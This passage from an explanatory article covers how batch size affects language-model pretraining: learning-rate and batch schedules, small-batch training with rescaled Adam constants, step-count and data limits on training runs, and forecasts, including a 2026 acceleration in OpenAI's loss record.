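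This is a narrow failure of the 2018 theory, whose derivation assumes the best learning rate for each batch size. With a low enough rate, even a small batch makes progress. Halving the learning rate in the condition above halves the minimum batch size. Zhou and colleagues used the same rate for batches that differed by a factor of more than 100, and they list this as a limitation. Their minimum and optimal batch sizes therefore apply when the learning rate is already fixed, and would change with a different rate.

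### Schedules that increase the batch

If the optimal batch size grows during training, no constant size is optimal for the whole run. When Zhou and colleagues grew the batch from 2 million to 6 million tokens, they got lower training loss and higher scores on English and Chinese exam questions than with a constant 4 million. This held for both a dense model with 2 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model that uses 538 million of its 4 billion parameters for each token. The mixture-of-experts model kept its advantage in exam scores through another 100 billion tokens of training, while the learning rate fell to a tenth of its value.

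The comparison does not isolate the effect of growing the batch. Over 500 billion tokens, the run with a growing batch took about 140,000 steps, 12% more than the 125,000 in the constant-batch run. A slightly smaller constant batch might have produced some of the same gain. The growing batch's advantage also nearly disappeared when the researchers cut weight decay from 0.1 to 0.01, which made both runs worse.

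The theory of Li, Bu and Xu gives an explicit formula for the schedule. In their equation, gradient noise at step t adds to the final loss in proportion to

η_t² / (B_t × R_t),

where η_t is the learning rate at that step, B_t the batch size and R_t the sum of the learning rates over the remaining steps. R_t measures how much training is left to correct the noise. Minimizing the total for a fixed number of tokens gives

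B_t proportional to η_t / √R_t.

With a constant learning rate, only R_t shrinks, so the batch grows. With a linear decay to zero, η_t and √R_t shrink together and cancel, so the batch size stays constant. A common schedule combines the two, keeping the learning rate constant for 90% of the steps and then lowering it linearly to zero. Under this schedule, the batch should start at 0.53 times its average size, rise to 2.3 times the average by the start of the decay, and stay there. With a learning-rate schedule of this type, the theory's batch schedule lowered the perplexity of a model with 1 billion parameters by 2.5%.

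The shape of the batch schedule depends only on the shape of the learning-rate schedule, so developers can reuse it across model sizes. Li, Bu and Xu combine it with a rule that makes the peak learning rate and weight decay inversely proportional to the square root of the number of steps. They saved 15% of compute on dense models and 6% on mixture-of-experts models. The derivation takes the average batch size as given, so developers still need a rule like Step Law to choose that average.

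Lowering the learning rate during training reduces the loss more than raising the batch size by the same factor. In theories that depend only on the ratio of learning rate to batch size, the two changes have the same effect. Li, Bu and Xu trained nine pairs of models with equal ratios at every step, changing the learning rate in one run and the batch size in the other. Changing the learning rate gave the lower loss in every pair, by 0.017 to 0.743.

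Developers mostly raise batch sizes in a few steps chosen by rule of thumb. According to the published reports that Li, Bu and Xu collected, Meta started training its 405-billion-parameter Llama model with 4 million tokens per batch, soon raised this to 8 million, and used 16 million after 2.87 trillion tokens. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on a similar amount of text with a constant 67 million. DeepSeek raised the batch to 94.4 million for the larger version of its V4 model. Meta's final value is near the 20 million that Step Law gives, while the other two are several times higher. These choices are weak evidence about which batch size gives the lowest loss, because developers also use large batches to finish sooner, and Kimi K2 used a different optimizer.

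### Whether small batches are worse or only badly tuned

Marek, Lotfi and colleagues argue in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) that small batches look bad because researchers leave some of Adam's settings unchanged when they reduce the batch size. Adam rescales updates using a running average of squared gradients. At each step it multiplies the old average by a constant, β₂, and adds a little of the new squared gradient. When β₂ is 0.95, a common value, the weight of an old gradient halves every 13.5 steps.

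This half-life, measured in tokens, depends on the batch size. Li, Zheng and colleagues used β₂ = 0.95 throughout their search. The half-life was 57 million tokens with their largest batches, of 4.2 million tokens, and 0.44 million with their smallest. With the smallest batches, the average therefore covered far less text and was much noisier.

Marek and colleagues propose keeping the half-life constant in tokens. When the batch changes from B_old to B_new, the constant becomes

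β₂,new = β₂,old^(B_new/B_old).

Going from 512 sequences to one raises β₂ from 0.95 to 0.9999.

Marek and colleagues tested batches of 1 to 4,096 sequences on a model with 30 million parameters, trained on 600 million tokens. For each batch size, they tuned the learning rate and both of Adam's averaging constants. The smallest batch, a single sequence, gave the lowest loss with Adam and with three other optimizers. Step Law, extrapolated to this budget, gives a best batch of about 60,000 tokens, or 117 of their sequences. They also repeated an earlier experiment that had found small batches to be worse. Slowing the decay of the squared-gradient average was enough to make small batches competitive.

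Later work supports the rescaling rule. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) reports that, for a fixed number of tokens, the best averaging length for AdamW in steps is roughly proportional to 1/B, so the length in tokens stays nearly constant.

Weight decay has a similar effect. AdamW's parameters behave like an average of recent updates, and this average covers a fraction B/(ηλD) of the run, where η is the learning rate and λ the weight decay. Bergsma and colleagues found that the best fraction is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of tokens per parameter. If a developer keeps the model, learning rate and weight decay fixed, only one batch size gives that fraction, and that batch size grows as about D^0.48. Leaving η and λ unchanged could therefore be enough to produce an apparent law for the best batch size, with an exponent in the range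 of the fitted rules.

In Bergsma and colleagues' runs with 610 million parameters, reducing the batch from the best size, 252 sequences, to 63 raised the loss by 0.032 with the default settings, by 0.020 with the learning rate tuned and by 0.016 with the weight decay tuned. Tuning the weight decay thus removed half of the increase. They do not know what causes the rest, but suggest Adam's averaging constants, which they did not tune, as one possibility.

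However, Porian and colleagues adjusted β₂ for small batches and still found that the best batch size grew with the model and its training data. They tried only a few values of β₂, so the tuning may have been incomplete. The tests by Marek and colleagues are also limited. They ran their full sweep on a very small model. For a model with 124 million parameters, they compared batches of 1 and 512 sequences and found similar losses, which does not rule out a better size in between. They confirmed their main findings on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, but they expect small batches to work best far from convergence. A small model trained on hundreds or thousands of tokens per parameter gets much closer to convergence, so a larger batch may still help it.

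The optimizer also affects how much an oversized batch raises the loss. *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026) trained a small GPT-2 model on 2.49 billion tokens and tuned the learning rate at each batch size. Increasing the batch from 0.5 million to 2 million tokens raised the loss from 3.370 to 3.956 with AdamW, but only from 3.309 to 3.364 with FOAM, a new optimizer. The larger batches had one run each, but the gap between the two optimizers is too large to be ordinary variation between runs.

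Very large batches leave too few steps, and a better optimizer can reduce the resulting increase in loss but has not eliminated it. Very small batches raise the loss only slightly, and tuning removes much of that increase. Step Law and similar rules are therefore best read as advice for AdamW with its usual constants. A developer who rescales those constants can probably use a batch size well below the recommended one without harm.

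This freedom has little practical value for large runs, because the batch must be large enough to split across thousands of chips. It matters more to someone training on one machine. Marek and colleagues advise using the smallest batch that keeps the hardware fully busy. They found that with very small batches, even plain SGD without momentum trained language models competitively, which saves the memory Adam uses for its running averages.

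## Training time, limited text and forecasts

The number of steps matters for forecasting how large training runs can become, because steps run one after another and adding chips does not reduce their number. Under the 2020 split, the number of steps hardly grows with the budget, so it barely limits the size of a run. Under the corrected split, it grows steadily, so the largest run that fits into a few months depends on how fast the batch size can grow. The corrected split also requires far more text, so developers may have to train on the same text more than once, and this repetition changes the best batch size.

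### From steps to months

Training time is the number of steps multiplied by the seconds each step takes. Suppose a developer trains a model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, using batches of 20 million tokens, so the run takes 1 million steps. For the run to finish in 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, each step can take at most 7.8 seconds. A step requires 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^7 = 1.2 × 10^20 operations, so at 5 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, the developer needs about 31,000 chips.

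With twice as many chips, the developer could double the batch to 40 million tokens and keep the same time per step. The time saved depends on the critical batch size. Bergsma and colleagues' law puts it at about 134 million tokens for this run. At that size, doubling the batch cuts the number of steps by 44%, and training takes 51 days. If the critical size is only 17 million tokens, where Merrill and colleagues saw it level off, the number of steps falls by 23% and training takes 69 days.

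The other option is to keep the batch size the same and divide each step among more chips. Chips can take different text from the batch, different layers of the model, different parts of the same matrix or, in a mixture-of-experts model, different experts. All four methods require the chips to exchange results. As each chip's share of the arithmetic shrinks, the chip spends more of its time waiting for data.

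Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* reports that Meta trained Llama 3.1 on around 16,000 chips for about two months. The published batch sizes imply about 1.15 million steps, so each step took roughly 4.5 seconds on average. At the final batch size of 16 million tokens, the run processed about 1,000 tokens per chip per step.

### How the step count limits a run

The table compares three assumptions for runs that must finish in 90 days. The first is Kaplan et al.'s split, with training at the critical batch size. The other two use 20 tokens per parameter. In one, the batch size grows with the number of training tokens, D, as Zhang and colleagues found (17.8 × D^0.47). In the other, the batch size stays at 17 million tokens.

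| Budget (operations) | 2020 split: steps | Time per step | Growing batch: steps | Time per step | Fixed batch: steps | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 16,000 | 480 s | 0.6 million | 13 s | 1.1 million | 7.2 s |
| 10^28 | 18,000 | 420 s | 2.0 million | 3.8 s | 11 million | 0.72 s |
| 10^30 | 21,000 | 370 s | 6.9 million | 1.1 s | 110 million | 0.07 s |

The 2020 split uses so few steps that each one can take minutes. At a compute budget of 10^28 operations, it gives a model with about 600 trillion parameters, compared with 9 trillion under the corrected split. A larger model allows more chips to share the work of each step.

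Adding chips cannot make a training step arbitrarily short, because the layers have to run in order. Epoch AI assumes at least 9 microseconds for each matrix multiplication and the communication that follows it. With two multiplications per layer in each of the forward and backward passes, a model with 120 layers needs at least 4 × 120 × 9 microseconds, or 4.3 milliseconds, per step. A 90-day run can therefore have at most 1.8 billion steps. With a batch of 4 million tokens and 20 tokens per parameter, the largest model that can be trained in that time has about 360 trillion parameters, and training it takes 1.6 × 10^31 operations. Epoch AI rounds these figures to 400 trillion and 2 × 10^31, and calls the limit the latency wall.

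This limit rises with the square of the batch size. Doubling the batch size allows twice as many tokens in the same number of steps, and hence a model twice as large, so training takes four times the compute. Under Kaplan et al.'s exponents, training would not take 1.8 billion steps at any conceivable budget.

### How batch growth moves the ceiling

As training runs grow, they become inefficient long before they become impossible. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, simulated runs on clusters of Nvidia chips. For each compute budget, their program tried every way to divide the work and searched for the smallest cluster that could finish in three months. They set their ceiling at the budget where chips fall below 80% of the speed a single chip can sustain.

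The simulation needs a rule for the critical batch size. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph reasoned that the closer a model is to a perfect predictor, the more samples are needed to detect the remaining difference. They therefore assumed that the critical batch size is inversely proportional to the reducible loss, the part of the loss above its lowest possible value. In the Chinchilla fits, reducible loss falls as about C^(−1/6), where C is compute, so the critical batch size grows as about C^(1/6). They scaled it from a starting value of 4.2 million tokens at 3 × 10^23 operations.

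For H100 chips and a dense model, the ceiling was 2 × 10^28 operations. The table shows how the ceiling changes with the rule for batch size. Epoch AI reports the result in the middle row, which comes from a rerun using Zhang and colleagues' law. The exponents are for compute, and the one in the middle row assumes 20 tokens per parameter.

| Rule for batch size | Exponent | Ceiling for efficient training | Batch size at the ceiling |
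|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.17 | 2 × 10^28 | 27 million tokens |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.24 | 3 × 10^30 | 340 million |
| DeepSeek | 0.33 | 3 × 10^33 | 26 billion |

Doubling the exponent raises the ceiling by a factor of over 100,000, partly because of depth. A deeper model has more layers to run in order, and in the Chinchilla experiments the number of layers grew as about the 0.27 power of model size. Under the baseline rule, the batch grows only slightly faster than the depth, so their effects on training time nearly cancel. Under the faster rules, the batch outgrows the depth by a wider margin, and each increase in the budget permits a still larger batch.

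The top ceiling requires batches about 275 times larger than the 94.4 million tokens that DeepSeek used for V4, so it is implausible as a forecast. The baseline looks too cautious, because developers have already exceeded its batch size of 27 million tokens on much smaller compute budgets. That comparison is inexact, since the largest disclosed batches were used for mixture-of-experts models, for which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allow larger batches. But if the critical batch size levels off at 17 million tokens, even the baseline is too high.

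Better hardware affects the ceiling less than the batch rule does. In the simulation, cutting all delays tenfold and linking every chip at the speed now available only within a small group raised the ceiling to 5 × 10^31 operations. The model leaves out chip failures, so all these figures are optimistic. Cost may limit training first. At rental prices in September 2024, a run of 10^30 operations would have cost more than a trillion dollars.

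Epoch AI expected developers to reach the baseline ceiling in about three years. It assumed that the largest known run, 5 × 10^25 operations in 2024, would grow four to five times a year, which implies about 10^27 by late 2026. Actual runs may be well below that. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and co-author of the 2018 and 2020 papers, said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations each, according to the Chinese news article *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (凤凰网, 2026). At least for Anthropic, the ceiling is much further away than the 2024 forecast suggested.

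Developers can also postpone the problem by training for longer, but only for a while. Epoch AI estimates that the training time of leading language models has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. Runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and if the trend continues, developers would reach that limit around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029).

### Batch sizes in actual runs

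Developers' own figures give a rough check on the fitted laws. Epoch AI gives GPT-3's batch size as 4 million tokens, but the GPT-3 paper lists 3.2 million. The last two columns show Step Law's optimal batch size and Bergsma and colleagues' critical batch size for each token count.

| Model | Training tokens | Context length | Batch size (tokens) | Optimal (Step Law) | Critical (Bergsma et al.) |
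|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 0.3 trillion | 2,048 | 3.2 million | 2.1 million | 19 million |
| Falcon-180B (2023) | 3.5 trillion | 2,048 | 4.2 million | 8.4 million | 60 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 15.6 trillion | 8,192 | up to 16 million | 20 million | 120 million |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 15.5 trillion | 4,096 | 67 million | 20 million | 120 million |

All four batch sizes are below the critical size, and the first three are within about a factor of two of Step Law's optimum. Kimi K2's batch size is more than three times the optimum, which saved a lot of time because the model took about 230,000 steps, a fifth as many as Llama 3.1 took on nearly the same number of tokens. DeepSeek V4's batch size of 94.4 million tokens would be optimal under Step Law only for a run of about 240 trillion tokens.

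The number of training steps has grown much faster than Kaplan et al.'s exponent of 0.03 implies. Llama 3.1 used about 120 times as much compute as GPT-3 and took 12 times as many steps. For that increase in compute, Kaplan et al.'s exponent implies 1.15 times as many steps, and the revised exponent of 0.26 implies 3.5 times as many. The actual increase was larger because Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 39 tokens per parameter and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on fewer than 2, while the batch size grew only fivefold.

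### When text runs short

The correction also made the supply of text a limit on training. For a budget of 10^30 operations, the 2020 split requires about 9 trillion tokens, fewer than Llama 3.1 used, while a ratio of twenty tokens per parameter requires 1.8 quadrillion. Epoch AI estimates that 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens will be available by 2030, counting images, video and repeated use of the same text. That would allow runs of 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 operations, a range that overlaps the limits set by training time.

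High-quality text will run out sooner, so researchers are studying how to train on the same text many times. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, October 2026) reports experiments with models of 153 million, 474 million and 1.5 billion parameters, mainly on a fixed set of 1 billion tokens. For each model, Min tried batches from 16 or 32 up to 512 sequences of 4,096 tokens, and tuned the learning rate, weight decay and number of passes over the data for each batch size.

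The best batch size was about 64 sequences, or 262,000 tokens, for all three models. For the largest model, reducing the batch from 512 to 64 sequences lowered the loss on unseen text from 3.124 to 2.977. The smaller batch also made more repetition worthwhile, with the loss reaching its minimum after 20 passes instead of 8.

Min attributes the benefit of smaller batches to gradient noise, which makes it harder for a model to memorize text it keeps seeing. The loss curves support this. Late in training, the model trained with 512 sequences per batch had a lower loss on the training text than the model trained with 64, but a higher loss on unseen text. Batches of 16 sequences were too small because the many extra steps eventually caused overfitting too.

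Rules for single-pass training give larger batches than Min's best. At the same compute, DeepSeek's rule gives 1.23 million tokens, 4.7 times Min's value, but it gives unusually large batches even without repetition. For the 20 billion tokens processed, Step Law gives a batch of about 0.44 million tokens, less than twice Min's value. Repetition therefore seems to favor smaller batches, though by less than the comparison with DeepSeek suggests.

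The best batch size also depends on what else is done to prevent overfitting. Min added three changes: packing the documents into new sequences on every pass, using one embedding table for both the model's input and output, and applying weight decay to that table. Together they lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's loss to 2.946 with 64 sequences per batch and 3.030 with 512, narrowing the gap between the two batch sizes from 0.147 to 0.084. For the two smaller models, the best batch size rose from 64 to 128 sequences. The best batch size also tended to be larger with more unique text.

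Training with small batches takes a long time. The best run with a batch of 64 sequences took about 76,000 steps, compared with 3,800 for the best run with 512. In Min's comparison, a large batch on 64 chips gave the lowest loss for a deadline equivalent to 8,000 steps, but a small batch on 16 chips did better when there was time for 32,000. A developer with repeated data and a loose deadline can therefore get a worse model by using more chips, if the extra chips only enlarge the batch.

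Min also extrapolated to a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion unique tokens. The fit gave 214 passes with a batch of 6.3 million tokens, or 340 million steps. At 2.1 seconds per step, training would take 22.6 years on 6,144 chips. Dividing the model across eight times as many chips would shorten this to about six years. The largest experiments used 1.5 billion parameters and 3 billion unique tokens, so the 22.6-year figure is only an illustration, as Min stresses, but it does show that training time could also constrain a developer with limited text.

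### Forecasts built on the 2020 split

Forecasters who relied on the 2020 split expected most new compute to go into increasing parameter counts. Nardo (2022), in *How should DeepMind's Chinchilla revise our AI forecasts?*, compared this expectation with 45 language models published between 2018 and August 2022. Parameters had grown about 3.0-fold a year and training tokens about 2.3-fold. With the same growth in compute, the 2020 split would have given 4.1-fold growth in parameters and 1.7-fold in tokens, and the Chinchilla split 2.4-fold and 2.8-fold. Actual growth fell between the two rules, so projections from either one would have been wrong.

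The correction had two opposing effects on forecasts of AI progress. It suggested faster progress because developers could immediately improve their models by dividing the same compute differently. Nardo estimates that Google wasted $9 million of the $12 million it spent training PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters. But for very large runs, the Chinchilla equation predicts a higher loss than Kaplan et al.'s laws, which suggested that progress would be slower. Nardo gives this second effect less weight because the 2020 laws had to fail at some scale anyway.

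Nardo also argued that the corrected split would exhaust the supply of text sooner, in December 2023 rather than May 2025, assuming a limit of 3.2 trillion tokens. The reasoning was sound, but the limit was far too low, since in 2024 Meta trained Llama 3.1 on nearly five times as much text.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on when transformative AI might arrive was less affected by the error. She estimated the compute needed to train a model of a given size, using anchors such as the human brain, and assumed that the required data grows somewhat more slowly than the number of parameters. Her assumption is closer to the corrected split than to Kaplan et al.'s compute-optimal split, in which tokens grow only as about N^0.36. Suppose a forecast used Kaplan et al.'s overfitting rule, in which data grows as N^0.74. For a model 1,000 times larger, switching to proportional growth would raise the required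 compute sixfold. If compute grows four to five times a year, that would delay the forecast date by little more than a year.

Another debate in 2020 was whether companies could afford far more training compute than they were using. GPT-3 had cost little compared with large companies' budgets, so some observers expected a sudden jump once a company trained a model with hundreds or thousands of times more compute. Under the 2020 split, training with 1,000 times more compute takes only 6 times more text. Under the corrected split it takes 32 times more, and by the rule of 20 tokens per parameter it takes about 32 trillion tokens in total. The web crawl that OpenAI had filtered for GPT-3 held 410 billion tokens. A company may have had the money for such a model in 2020, but it would first have had to collect the text.

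### The acceleration in 2026

Cotra later joined METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, where she helped analyze the loss record that OpenAI published in November 2026. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out code from OpenAI's codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the record. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

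Progress was less steady than the first line implies. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists OpenAI's loss figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. That drop of 0.08 is more than the line falls in three years, which suggests that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and the start of 2026.

A scaling law can show how unusual the later change is. It assumes the same architecture, data and training method at every budget. On Kaplan et al.'s corrected trend, the loss falls as C^−0.05, where C is training compute. If compute per run grows four to five times a year, a loss of 0.90 should fall by 0.06 to 0.07 in a year. The measured rate was a third of that before February 2026 and more than twice that afterwards. OpenAI would have needed about 45 times as much compute after a year to get a fall of 0.156 from compute alone. These estimates are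 rough because Kaplan et al. measured the exponent on web text and OpenAI's test is on code.

The law doesn't explain why the loss fell faster. More compute moves a model along the curve, and a better recipe lowers the whole curve, but either could produce the same record of losses and dates. A change in the training data could also lower the loss on code more than the loss on other text. To separate these causes, researchers would need to know the compute used to train each model and, ideally, the losses of the old and new recipes at equal compute.

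One explanation for the steep slope is that OpenAI was catching up. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong post, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used compute it already had. The post cites OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition. This explanation fits the timing and the flat period before the steep slope. If it is right, the slope is partly a one-time recovery, and extrapolating it would be a mistake.

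The other main explanation is that developers are finding better training recipes faster, perhaps with help from AI. A comment quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes a very large part of the acceleration in AI research to gains in compute efficiency. McCandlish's figure for Claude models also supports this explanation, since those models advanced the frontier with fairly modest training runs. Both explanations could be true, and the published data do not show how much each contributed.

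Anthropic's loss curve is of limited use. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that the two companies measure loss on different data and in different units, so only the shapes of their curves can be compared.

Even a correct forecast of loss would leave much of a model's ability unexplained. GPT-4o and OpenAI's later o3 had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) estimates that, among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a fixed loss rises about half as fast as at the frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%.

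The 2026 break in OpenAI's loss trend does not appear in two broader capability indices either. METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, which could explain the mismatch, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, and thinks a wave of advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027. OpenAI's mathematical breakthroughs began with a model whose loss was about 0.76. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the rate of improvement since February 2026, compared with nearly three years at the earlier rate.
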